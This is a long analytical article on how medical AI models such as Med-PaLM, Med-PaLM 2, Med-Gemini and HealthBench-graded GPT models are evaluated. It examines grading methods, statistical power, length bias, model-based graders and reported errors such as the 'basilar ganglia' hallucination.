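The other two questions concern harm. Graders imagined a patient or clinician acting on the answer, then estimated how bad the consequences could be, on a scale from no harm to death, and how likely they were. The scale comes from a US government format for reporting harm to patients during care. Physicians often disagree on such ratings even for real incidents whose circumstances they know, so Singhal and colleagues treated their graders' ratings as subjective estimates.

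For each criterion, such as "no harm", the researchers calculate the share of answers that got the best grade. They then use bootstrapping to estimate how much that share depends on which answers happened to be in the test. They draw 140 answers at random from the original 140, allowing repeats, and recalculate the share. After they do this 1,000 times, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If several graders judged each answer, the researchers have to draw each answer with all its grades, because three grades of one answer carry less information than grades of three different answers.

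### Med-PaLM against clinicians

Nine clinicians graded the answers, with only one clinician per answer. Five people in India without a medical background separately judged whether the answers were helpful.

| Share of answers that... | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| contain incorrect or inappropriate material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
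| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| show correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| are biased or wrong for some patients | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| are helpful, according to the lay graders | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM's answers were about level with the clinicians' on agreement with consensus and on harm, the result Singhal and colleagues stress. The improvement over Flan-PaLM is far too large to be chance, and it came from very little training. But with 140 answers, the comparison with clinicians is imprecise. The clinicians' harm rate of 5.7% represents eight answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 10%. Med-PaLM's true rate could be well below the clinicians' or nearly double it, and the study would probably not have detected the difference.

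About 26 of Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect material, compared with two of the clinicians', a difference too large to be explained by chance. The graders must have considered most of this material minor, since they judged only about eight of Med-PaLM's answers potentially harmful. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning made the model's answers more detailed, which reduced omissions but created more opportunities for error. They concluded that Med-PaLM remained inferior to clinicians, which is consistent with the lay graders' preference for the clinicians' answers.

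Because each answer received only one grade, it is also impossible to tell whether a low grade reflects a poor answer or a strict grader. Singhal and colleagues listed this among the study's limits, and Google used more graders for the next model.

### Med-PaLM 2 in direct comparisons

For Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues recruited 15 physicians, six from the US, five from India and four from the UK, and had three of them grade each new answer to the same 140 questions. The graders rated answers by Med-PaLM 2, Med-PaLM and physicians as broadly comparable, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of criteria.

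The correction is necessary because testing twelve criteria, each with a one-in-20 risk of a false alarm, gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, used here, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives one in 240 for twelve. This makes real differences harder to detect. With 140 questions and one grade per answer, if 93% of the physicians' answers got the top grade on some criterion, the model would have to score about 11 percentage points lower before the difference counted as significant. Three grades per answer lower that figure somewhat, but the study was still too small to distinguish the model from the physicians, and Singhal and colleagues describe it as underpowered.

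The Med-PaLM 2 paper switched to pairwise ranking and a larger sample. Graders saw two answers to the same question and, on each of nine criteria, chose one or declared a tie. The sample combined the earlier 140 questions with 1,000 more from the same collections, leaving 1,066 after duplicates were removed. A display fault eliminated eight of the pairs that compared Med-PaLM 2 with a physician.

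Graders preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to the physicians' on eight of the nine criteria, all with P values below 0.001. They thought its answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time, and they also favoured it on comprehension, recall, reasoning, omissions, demographic bias, and the severity and likelihood of harm. The physicians did better on the remaining criterion, which asks which answer has more content that it shouldn't, "either because it is inaccurate or irrelevant". Because this criterion combines errors with irrelevant content, the result doesn't show whether the model was wrong more often or just wordier.

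Pairwise ranking is more sensitive than separate grades because it can detect a slight difference between two answers that both deserve the top grade. For the same reason, a 72.9% win rate doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The model could win most pairs by a margin that no patient would notice, and the separate grades on the 140 questions suggest that many of the margins were small. The eight wins are also not eight separate pieces of evidence, because a grader who likes an answer overall will tend to favour it on most of the criteria.

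Google had also fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on other questions from the same three collections. This is legitimate, but it prepared the model for this type of question. It may have given the model a similar advantage when Singhal and colleagues compared its answers to the 140 questions with those of two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the January 2024 version of GPT-4. Physicians rated the three models as comparable on most criteria, but gave Med-PaLM 2 significantly better grades for likelihood of harm.

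Med-PaLM 2 also beat its predecessor, Med-PaLM, on eight criteria. On unwanted content, graders marked Med-PaLM 2's answer as worse in 18.4% of pairs and Med-PaLM's in 21.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.12). They declared a tie in the other 60% or so.

Ordinary questions may be too easy to expose a model's faults, so the team also wrote adversarial questions to provoke harmful or biased answers. One set covers subjects such as drug use, suicide, obesity, COVID-19, medical misinformation and racial bias in formulas for kidney function. Another covers health equity, including access to care, quality of care, and living and working conditions. Many of the questions only hint at a request for medical advice. Four physicians graded each answer and gave 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers the lowest risk of harm, compared with 79.4% of Med-PaLM's. Med-PaLM 2 also did better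 on every other criterion.

The improvement over Med-PaLM is clear, but nearly one answer in ten still fell short of the best grade. No physician answered the adversarial questions, so the model's 90.6% cannot be compared with a human score. Singhal and colleagues warn that the two sets are too limited for a full assessment of safety or bias.

### Twenty questions from real consultations

Consumer questions are short and general, so to get closer to clinical work, the team used questions that Stanford specialists had sent to a consultation service in 2017 and 2018. The service had answered them by analysing the records of similar patients. Of 100 questions, 66 didn't depend on information that only Stanford had, and three clinicians with no access to Med-PaLM 2 chose 20 of those.

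Each question got three answers: one from a specialist in the relevant field, one from a generalist and one from Med-PaLM 2 using chain of retrieval, a method of checking its claims against search results. Twelve other physicians (eleven generalists and one specialist in the field) then ranked the three answers by usefulness without knowing who had written them.

The specialist graders preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while the generalist graders liked the two about equally. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time.

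With one specialist grader per question, the 65% preference for the model's answers over the generalists' is 13 questions out of 20. If the two had been equally good, the model would still have won 13 or more about one time in eight. Specialist graders preferred the specialists' answers to the model's on 60%, or 12 questions, and a result at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. The ranking of specialist, model and generalist is plausible, but 20 questions are too few to establish it. Having eleven generalist graders per question gives a more precise estimate of generalists' preferences, but only for the same 20 questions.

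Graders also marked each answer for elements "so incorrect as to cause patient harm". For the eleven generalist graders, an answer counted as harmless only if more than 80% of them judged it harmless, so three dissenting votes were enough to flag it.

| Harmless answers out of 20 | Med-PaLM 2 | Generalists' answers | Specialists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven generalist graders, over 80% agreement | 16 | 17 | 15 |
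| One specialist grader per answer | 17 | 19 | 18 |

The generalist graders flagged four of the model's 20 answers and three of the generalists' 20. One more vote on a borderline case might have removed this difference. The 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 44% for the model and about 3% to 38% for the generalists. These counts are compatible with the model's answers being several times as dangerous as the generalists' or several times safer.

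Three of the generalists' answers were flagged as harmful. The difference would have been statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, only if at least ten of the model's answers, half of its total, had been flagged. A study would need about 900 answers from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true harm rates of 20% and 15%.

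The paper's abstract states that both groups rated Med-PaLM 2 "to be as safe as physician answers". This goes further than the counts, which Singhal and colleagues say in the results "do not suggest a substantial difference". A test this small would have missed most differences that a hospital would care about. The paper describes it as a pilot, not intended as a large-scale evaluation.

At least three of the eleven generalists saw potential harm in five of the specialists' 20 answers, which is odd because the generalists also ranked the specialists' answers as the most useful. Those five answers may really have contained something dangerous, or the generalists may have been wary of advice outside their own experience. The study had no independent record of what was correct, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

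### How far the grades can be trusted

The longest-standing objection to the Med-PaLM 2 results is that the model's answers were longer than the physicians'. On the 140 questions, the median answer was 794 characters long for Med-PaLM 2, 565.5 for Med-PaLM and 337.5 for physicians.

A longer answer has more room for relevant facts, visible reasoning and advice on when to see a doctor. It should therefore do better on recall, reasoning and omissions, and perhaps on harm, even if its author knows no more medicine, but worse on unwanted content. The graders' ratings closely match this pattern, with the model ahead on everything except unwanted content. Length probably explains part of the result, but the study provides no way to measure how much. Asking physicians to write 800 characters, or limiting the model to 340, would have helped.

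Length can't be the whole explanation. Med-PaLM 2's answers were also about 40% longer than Med-PaLM's, but graders did not find more unwanted content in them, so the extra text seems to have been useful. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have raised the model's grades and point out that the right length depends on context missing from the test. When someone asks whether a symptom is worrying, the best response may be a question about their medical history, but a test that grades a single answer gives little credit for asking one.

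The physicians also wrote for an imagined reader, and each gave only one answer to a question. Some might have written much more for a frightened patient, or much less for one they had known for years. The paper acknowledges that this is a limited sample of what physicians can do, but suggests that writing without context may reflect how some advice is given in practice. It recommends that future studies specify the scenario and collect several physicians' answers to each question, so that the model can be compared with the range among doctors.

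Another weakness is that nobody had formally validated the grading form. Validation would involve checking that the criteria measure what their names suggest and that a grader gives the same answer the same grade on another day. McKinney and colleagues describe published instruments, such as QUEST, that could replace each team's home-made form and let researchers pool results across studies.

Singhal and colleagues respond to the validation problem with their data on agreement between graders. Three physicians graded each answer to the 140 questions, and their agreement was "very good" on ten of the twelve criteria and "good" on the other two. The measure was Randolph's kappa:

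κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of grader pairs that agree and k is the number of possible grades. A κ of 0 means graders agreed as often as expected if they had picked grades at random, with each grade equally likely, and a κ of 1 means they agreed perfectly. The paper classes κ values above 0.8 as very good and above 0.6 as good.

High agreement is less reassuring when nearly every answer gets a good grade. Two graders who each mark 5% of answers as faulty at random and pass the rest would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of answers. With two possible grades, κ = (0.905 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.81, which counts as "very good" agreement even though they graded at random. Singhal and colleagues had reason to use this measure, since other common measures are unreliable when faults are rare, and their physicians surely did better than random. But the published κ doesn't measure how often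 the physicians agreed on which answers were faulty, which is the agreement that matters for safety.

Agreement was lower on two criteria, missing content and unnecessary content, which are also the most directly connected with length. Agreement was measured only for the separate grades on the 140 questions, not for the pairwise rankings. There was therefore no check on whether another physician would have chosen the same answers in the best-known result, the eight wins out of nine.

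Graders could agree perfectly and still prefer an incorrect answer. They judged answers from their own knowledge, without an answer key, so a panel may prefer an answer containing a mistake that is common among doctors. In the consultation pilot, specialist graders saw a larger difference between the model's answers and the generalists' answers than generalist graders did, which hints at how much the grader's expertise can matter. Singhal and colleagues concluded that highly specialised graders will become more important as models approach the level of physicians. Grades can also vary with place and time, because doctors' ideas of harm differ between countries and the scientific consensus changes.

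### Rubrics that another model scores

Grading by physician panels is slow. Comparing Med-PaLM 2 with physicians on nine criteria and more than 1,000 questions took about 9,500 judgements, and physicians must repeat the grading for each new model. McKinney and colleagues still call human review the gold standard, but note that it scales poorly and that reviewers may not reach a consensus. In the main alternative, physicians write down in advance what a good answer to each question contains, and a language model checks the answers against those criteria.

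The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries took part, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. The benchmark has 5,000 realistic conversations, in areas from emergency medicine to global health. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria, an average of nearly ten per conversation.

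Each criterion describes one thing that an answer might do, and it is worth a positive or negative number of points. Most criteria belong to a single conversation. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many conversations, and one of them concerns emergency referral. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it. The score for an answer is

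score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

As an invented example, take the question about blood in phlegm and a rubric of four criteria:

- +7: advises urgent care if there is a lot of blood or trouble breathing
- +5: asks how much blood there is and how long this has been going on
- +3: mentions common causes such as bronchitis
- −6: states that the symptom is harmless

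The positive points add up to 15. An answer that advises urgent care and mentions bronchitis scores 10/15, or 67%. If it also calls the symptom harmless, the score drops to 4/15, or 27%. A model's score is the average over conversations.

HealthBench's criteria show much more clearly than Google's form why an answer lost points. A criterion like "asks how much blood there is" also gives credit for asking the patient a question, which the Med-PaLM comparisons hardly did. But the scores depend on who chooses the criteria and their weights. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark with rubrics generated from clinical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for letting individual doctors set the weights without a stated reason and for having no formal link between the criteria and the strength of the medical evidence. A doctor who gave seven points for bronchitis and three for urgent care would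 produce a different ranking of answers.

The other question is whether GPT-4.1 applies the criteria as a physician would. OpenAI collected 60,896 physician grades on the consensus criteria to find out. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, which treats "met" and "not met" as separate detection problems. For each of them,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. It avoids the weakness in Randolph's kappa when most grades are the same. The two random graders from the earlier example would get an F1 of 0.95 for passing answers and 0.05 for faulty ones, so a macro-F1 of 0.50.

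GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, well above chance but well below perfect. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test with Google's open model Gemma 4 as grader and found 0.698 for the model and 0.672 for physicians compared with their colleagues. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, found the opposite order on a small English subset, with 0.67 for the model graders and 0.728 for the physicians. So a good model grader agrees with a physician about as often as a second physician would.

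Physicians can score the same answer quite differently. When two Japanese physicians scored the same 78 cases, their scores differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A difference that size could mean a score of 43% instead of 67%. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that the graders share.

OpenAI's physician grades also cover only the 34 consensus criteria, which make up a small part of a typical rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of the AI-generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. It applied 41,180 criteria, 85% of which were each specific to a single conversation. Agreement between the grading model and physicians on such criteria remains largely unmeasured, at least in OpenAI's data.

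A HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which model did the grading, because different graders give different scores. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma 4 was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the consensus ones. No single correction could account for both differences, so the paper did not compare its results with published HealthBench scores. On a Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a physician-aligned grader did for all 11 models tested.

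McKinney and colleagues recommend keeping the grader fixed throughout a study, checking a sample of its grades against people's, and choosing a grader from a different model family, because models can strongly favor output from their own family. OpenAI did the first two, but its grader, GPT-4.1, is an OpenAI model, and most of the prominent scores are for OpenAI's models. *JHealthBench-L* sensibly reported a second grader's ranking whenever the main grader and a tested model came from the same developer.

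HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. In a 2025 chart, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its reasoning model o3. By September 2026, scores on the original benchmark had nearly stopped rising, according to figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, covers tasks that clinicians, rather than patients, bring to a model.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | Mean length (characters) | HealthBench, length-adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, length-adjusted |
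|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

The length-adjusted columns exist because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion, a problem that also affected Med-PaLM 2. OpenAI now subtracts points for answers above 2,000 characters and adds some for shorter ones, at a rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters on HealthBench. GPT-5.5 wrote 313 characters more than the baseline on average and lost 1.9 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 236 fewer and gained 1.4. The adjustment turns a 2.8-point lead for GPT-5.5 into a half-point lead for Sol. The choice of rate is a judgement about how much brevity is worth, and here it determines which model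 scores higher.

Google's study made no such adjustment, and its physicians wrote less than half as much as the model. OpenAI's 2025 statement that its models outperformed doctors on HealthBench deserves the same caution if the doctors' answers were also shorter. Some rubrics penalize excess text more directly, subtracting points for each unsupported addition. According to *EvidenceAgentBench*, such penalties account for most of the gap between the leading models on two industry benchmarks, which cover interpreting pathology reports and clinical-trial documents. Med-PaLM 2 also did worse than physicians in only one respect, which was adding content that didn't belong.

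OpenAI believes HealthBench scores are close to a "noise ceiling", the point at which disagreement among graders and quirks in the criteria hide any further improvement. Even an excellent answer will miss points that a particular doctor happened to want, so a score of 58 probably doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra gets 42% of medicine wrong. HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset, still leaves some room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score there is 36.6, against 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking the best models, and reports that gains on it have been much better at predicting gains on the company's other, unpublished tests.

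OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes working with physicians both to measure progress and to improve ChatGPT's answers. This is a reasonable way to build a product, but a model developed towards a set of criteria may improve on those criteria faster than it improves at medicine. The same could have happened with MedQA. Because HealthBench's conversations and rubrics are public, outsiders can at least run it with a different grader, which they can't do with the physician panels behind Med-PaLM 2.

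## Reading images, scans and long patient records

Doctors work from short questions, X-rays, scans, tissue samples and patient records that can run to hundreds of thousands of words. Google tested Med-PaLM M and Med-Gemini on all of these.

### How images and records get into a language model

To give a language model an image, developers attach a vision encoder, a second neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers like those the model uses for text. For a chest X-ray, the process is:

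1. Software resizes the image to a fixed format, 224 by 224 pixels for Med-PaLM M and 768 by 768 for Med-Gemini.
2. The vision encoder converts the pixels into a sequence of number lists.
3. The model receives that sequence along with written instructions.
4. The model generates a report one fragment at a time, as it would answer any other prompt.

Med-Gemini gets nearly twelve times as many pixels as Med-PaLM M, but resizing can still blur fine details such as a hairline fracture.

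In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, Yang, Xu, Sellergren and colleagues (2024) fed CT scans to Gemini's video encoder, treating successive cross-sections as video frames. They converted nearly the full range of tissue densities to a scale from 0 to 1, on which fresh blood and normal brain differ by only one or two hundredths. Radiologists usually view head scans in a much narrower range to bring out this difference, so the conversion may have made bleeding harder to detect.

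Genetic data needs a stranger conversion. A polygenic risk score adds up many small inherited effects on one disease or trait:

score = Σ βᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and βᵢ is the variant's estimated effect. Yang and colleagues calculated scores for 7,415 traits per person and turned them into a picture made of 8-by-8-pixel squares, with the scores as colour values. The vision encoder processes it like any other image.

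Health records are already text, so a model can read them without an encoder, but it must accept very long prompts. Gemini 1.5 accepts up to a million tokens (fragments of text).

### Chest X-ray reports

Med-PaLM M came first. For *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023), Google had four thoracic radiologists in India compare reports on 246 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, one of them ranked the original report and one from each of three sizes of the model, all unlabelled. The radiologists preferred the best model's report to the original in 40.5% of cases. In a separate grading, they found an average of 0.25 clinical errors and 0.12 omissions per report from that model.

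The middle-sized model, with 84 billion weights, performed best. The largest, with 562 billion, beat the original only 32.0% of the time and was no better than the middle-sized model at classifying images. Both used the same vision encoder, and a larger language model may not help much if the encoder has already lost the relevant detail.

Google left out X-rays whose original reports mentioned earlier examinations or several views. That was fair to a model given one image, but comparing a new X-ray with the last one is a large part of a radiologist's work.

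Med-Gemini-2D had a harder task, since it had to write the conclusions of each report as well as the findings. Yang and colleagues tested it on two sets of cases. MIMIC-CXR comes from the emergency department of a US hospital, and Med-Gemini had trained on other X-rays from the same dataset. IND1, from a hospital group in India, was not used in training. Readers compared each generated report with the original, without knowing which was which, and judged whether each would lead to correct care. A generated report counted as "clinically acceptable" if it would lead to correct care, even if the original was more detailed.

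| Cases | Equal to or better than the original, normal X-rays | Equal to or better than the original, abnormal X-rays | Clinically acceptable, all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 306 cases | 57% | 43% | 72% |
| IND1, 300 cases | 96% | 65% | 88% |

The results for abnormal X-rays are more informative, because a report that finds nothing wrong will suit most normal ones. On abnormal MIMIC-CXR cases, Med-Gemini scored 43%, one point above Flamingo-CXR, an earlier Google model. On abnormal IND1 cases, it led by 12 points. The measure compares each generated report with the hospital's original, so part of the gap between the two sets may come from how detailed the originals were.

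The 72% figure also means that 28% of the grades on MIMIC-CXR went to reports that would have led to the wrong care when the original report would not have. Typical faults were missed nodules, missed collapsed lungs and unchecked tube positions.

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues calculated them after removing grades where a reader judged that neither report would lead to correct care. If all five readers graded every case, that removed about 5% of the grades. Counting them as failures would lower the acceptable share from 72% to about 68% on MIMIC-CXR and from 88% to about 83% on IND1.

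Yang and colleagues dropped two of the original seven readers after the study because those two readers' grades barely agreed with the grades of the two thoracic specialists. Removing unreliable readers is defensible, but it shows how much the result of such a study can depend on who the readers are.

The model sometimes described things it could not have seen. In one example in the paper, it was given only a frontal X-ray but reported that the chest was deeper than normal from front to back, which radiologists usually judge from a side view. The patient did have the lung disease that this sign suggests, so the model may have added a phrase that often appears in reports on such patients.

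### Head CT reports

The results for three-dimensional scans were much weaker. Med-Gemini-3D was trained on 657,719 CT volumes with their reports, and one US radiologist graded the reports it wrote for 92 head and neck scans. The radiologist judged 53% of them clinically acceptable (95% confidence interval about 43% to 63%) and only 17% as good as the original reports or better.

Med-Gemini did worse on normal scans (45% acceptable) than on abnormal ones (57%). A normal scan has no findings to miss, so most of the failures on those 27 scans were presumably invented findings. The radiologist's notes are consistent with this, since about half of the serious errors across all the scans were hallucinations, such as a cyst or a subdural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull) that was not there. The other half were missed findings. A false report of a haematoma could send a healthy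 person for urgent treatment.

The model was at a disadvantage because it saw only one series of images from each study, while the original radiologist had them all. But each report had only one grader, the same weakness as in the first Med-PaLM study. Corrado and Barral accurately announced that more than half of the reports would lead to the same care recommendations as a radiologist's, but nearly half would not. Yang and colleagues call the CT work a proof of concept that falls short of clinical use.

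### Skin, eye and tissue images

For most other images, Yang and colleagues compared Med-Gemini-2D with the general-purpose Gemini Ultra and with a model built for the particular task.

| Task and measure | Gemini Ultra | Med-Gemini-2D | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chest conditions, CheXpert X-rays (average F1) | 42.6% | 48.3% | 60.6% |
| Three chest conditions, ChestX-ray14 (average F1) | 34.2% | 46.7% | 58.3% |
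| Six types of skin lesion (accuracy) | 60.6% | 73.3% | 76.9% |
| Any diabetic lesion in the retina (accuracy) | 58.6% | 84.9% | 94.7% |

Medical tuning improved performance on every task, but the specialised model still did better on each, although the gap on skin lesions could be due to chance. The X-rays in the first two rows came from collections that Med-Gemini had not trained on. On MIMIC-CXR, which it had trained on, its average F1 for the five conditions in the first row was 90.7%. The labels and the selection of cases also differed, so the lower score in the first row can't be attributed entirely to the change of hospital. For fractures, its F1 was 5.5%, against 27.8% for the specialised model.

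The retina result shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Med-Gemini detected 96.3% of the eyes with lesions and the specialised model detected 96.8%, but Med-Gemini correctly cleared only 73.5% of healthy eyes, compared with 92.6% for the specialised model. If a clinic screened 1,000 eyes and 200 had lesions, Med-Gemini would flag about 193 of those and 212 healthy eyes, while the specialised model would flag about 194 and 59. Med-Gemini also failed on three other signs of diabetic eye disease, answering "absent" for most images. Two of those signs were growths of new blood vessels, which mark the advanced stage that threatens sight.

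The specialised retina model was trained on about 200 times as much labelled data as Med-Gemini, so the comparison is weak evidence of what Med-Gemini's design could achieve with equal training.

For tissue samples, Yang and colleagues tested the model's vision encoder rather than its written answers. They fitted a simple classifier to the encoder's output for small patches of each slide. The encoder outperformed Gemini Ultra's on nine of eleven tasks but was no better on any task than an encoder trained only for pathology.

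The skin photographs are also a clear case of overlap between training and test data. The collection has 2,298 images of 1,641 lesions. When Google tested Med-PaLM M, it split the collection by image, so photographs of one patient could appear in both the training and test sets, and reported 88.0% accuracy. Saab and colleagues found that Med-Gemini-M 1.5 scored 85.9% on that split and 78.8% when all of a patient's photographs were in the same set. The seven-point difference is probably mostly due to the model having seen photographs of the same patients in training.

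### Disease risk from genetic data

Med-Gemini-Polygenic predicted who had a disease from the picture of risk scores plus age, sex and body mass index. For each disease, Yang and colleagues tested it on 200 people with the disease and 200 without, all from UK Biobank, a large British research collection. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 50%.

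The model had a higher AUC than the standard linear method for seven of the eight outcomes it was trained on, including type 2 diabetes, stroke and coronary artery disease. The exception was glaucoma, although Corrado and Barral list it among the outcomes where the model did better. On six related conditions it was not trained on, the model roughly matched the linear method, which had been trained on the most closely correlated outcome. The model's advantage seems to come from interactions that a simple sum misses, such as a genetic risk that may matter more at one age or weight than another.

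With 400 people, an AUC near 70% is uncertain by about five points either way, so small leads on individual diseases are weak evidence of a real difference. Yang and colleagues also warn that the AUCs are upper bounds, because the effect estimates behind the risk scores came from UK Biobank as well. All the participants had European ancestry, and polygenic scores often work less well in other groups.

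### Finding one mention in a long record

Saab and colleagues tested whether Med-Gemini-M 1.5 could find a condition mentioned only once in a patient's notes. They built 200 examples, each between 200,000 and 700,000 words long, from the records of 44 intensive care patients. The model first had to retrieve every relevant passage and then decide whether the patient had the condition. The second step is hard because a note that a patient received an antibiotic due to concern about sepsis, for example, does not establish that the patient had sepsis.

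Med-Gemini had a precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) of 0.77, a recall (the share of real conditions it found) of 0.76 and an F1 score of 0.77. An older system built on hand-written rules had a precision of 0.85, a recall of 0.73 and an F1 score of 0.78. Saab and colleagues describe Med-Gemini's performance as "on-par" in their results but as state-of-the-art in the abstract.

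Med-Gemini's F1 of 0.77 is only slightly better than the 0.75 that a program would score by always answering "yes". Three physicians judged that the condition was present in 121 of the 200 examples, so such a program would have a precision of 0.605 and a recall of 1. Med-Gemini found the condition in about 92 of those 121 examples and wrongly reported it in about 27 of the other 79.

The test may also have been unfair to Med-Gemini, because the older system chose the examples and physicians judged each one from the passages that system had retrieved. The answer key would not reflect any evidence Med-Gemini found elsewhere in the record. Med-Gemini's main advantage is that it needed only a prompt with one example, while the older system needs new rules for new conditions.

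### Summaries and referral letters

Saab and colleagues also had physicians compare documents written by Med-Gemini-M 1.0 with ones written by experts, without telling them which was which. The comparison covered 31 after-visit summaries for patients, 25 referral letters and 25 plain-language versions of research reviews.

| Document and criterion | Expert preferred | Tie | Med-Gemini preferred |
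|---|---|---|---|
| After-visit summary, overall | 32% | 3% | 65% |
| After-visit summary, accuracy | 19% | 55% | 26% |
| After-visit summary, coverage | 48% | 16% | 35% |
| Referral letter, overall | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| Plain-language summary, overall | 12% | 0% | 88% |
| Plain-language summary, accuracy | 52% | 8% | 40% |

The referral letter result is striking even with only 25 examples. Three physicians judged every letter, and the experts' version never won. The physicians were choosing a draft to edit, which is a realistic use.

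The abstract's claim that Med-Gemini surpassed human experts is too broad, because the model did not clearly surpass them on accuracy. For after-visit summaries, Saab and colleagues report a significant result on accuracy (P < 0.001), but their test counts ties as successes for the model, so it would get a perfect score even if its summaries were identical to the experts'. Without the ties, the model won eight comparisons and lost six. In the plain-language summaries, the experts' versions won on accuracy slightly more often, while the model won every comparison on reading level. Physicians seem to have preferred the model's documents mainly because they were shorter and easier to read. Saab and colleagues did not count how many documents contained an error that could harm a patient.

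### The "basilar ganglia" error

One head CT report that Yang and colleagues chose as an example describes an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", an area of tissue killed by a past stroke. The brain has basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but no basilar ganglia. Google presented the finding as one the original radiologist had missed.

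According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the error and told Google and the paper's authors. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without acknowledging the change. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the original wording and added a caption. The paper, which has more than 50 authors and was reviewed by medical professionals, still contained the error when the article appeared. The AI Incident Database's *Google Healthcare AI Model Med‑Gemini Allegedly Produces Non‑Existent 'Basilar Ganglia' Term* dates the article to 4 August 2025, some 15 months after the paper.

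According to Google's caption, "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and the meaning is unchanged. This is plausible, since radiologists usually dictate their reports and Med-Gemini trained on hundreds of thousands of them. The word "left" also suggests the basal ganglia, which come in pairs, rather than the basilar artery, which runs along the midline. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that a hallucination was much more likely than a typo. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that learns a misspelling from its data will reproduce it without any sign of doubt.

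The case is better evidence about checking than about the model's accuracy. Dozens of people had reason to read that figure carefully, and the error still got through, probably because readers who know the anatomy see the word they expect. A radiologist who signs off AI drafts all day could make the same mistake. Jonathan Chen of Stanford described the problem to The Verge as automation bias, in which people stop looking for errors in a system that is usually right. But no patient's treatment depended on the figure, and a radiologist with the scan open might have been more careful. A single error also can't show how often such errors occur. The grades on the 92 CT reports are much better evidence of that, and they are more worrying.

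### Outside checks and the wording of the prompt

Google's papers include few comparisons with other companies' models. Yang and colleagues could test only Google's models because of restrictions in their data licences. Saab and colleagues compared Med-Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4V on 934 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where Med-Gemini scored 69.7% and GPT-4V 61.0%. These quizzes offer five answers and date back to 2005, so they share the weaknesses of MedQA. GPT-4V is several generations old, so the result does not show how Med-Gemini would compare with the general-purpose models of 2026.

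Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, tried MedGemma on X-rays in 2025 and described the results to The Verge. When the prompt included the patient's age and sex, the model correctly identified a problem on a rib X-ray. When Gichoya asked only what the same image showed, it described a normal adult chest. On another X-ray, which showed gas under the diaphragm, one wording of the prompt produced the right answer and a slightly different one produced several false diagnoses.

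Two X-rays are too few to generalize from, and MedGemma has been updated twice since. But Google's researchers saw something similar in Med-Gemini. Saab and colleagues noted that it left mild wear in the spine out of its report under some prompts, especially those that directed it to another part of the body. Yang and colleagues found that it could recover a missed finding if they supplied the first words of the report. Given the opening "In the lung there is…", for example, it added the fluid in the lungs that it had missed.

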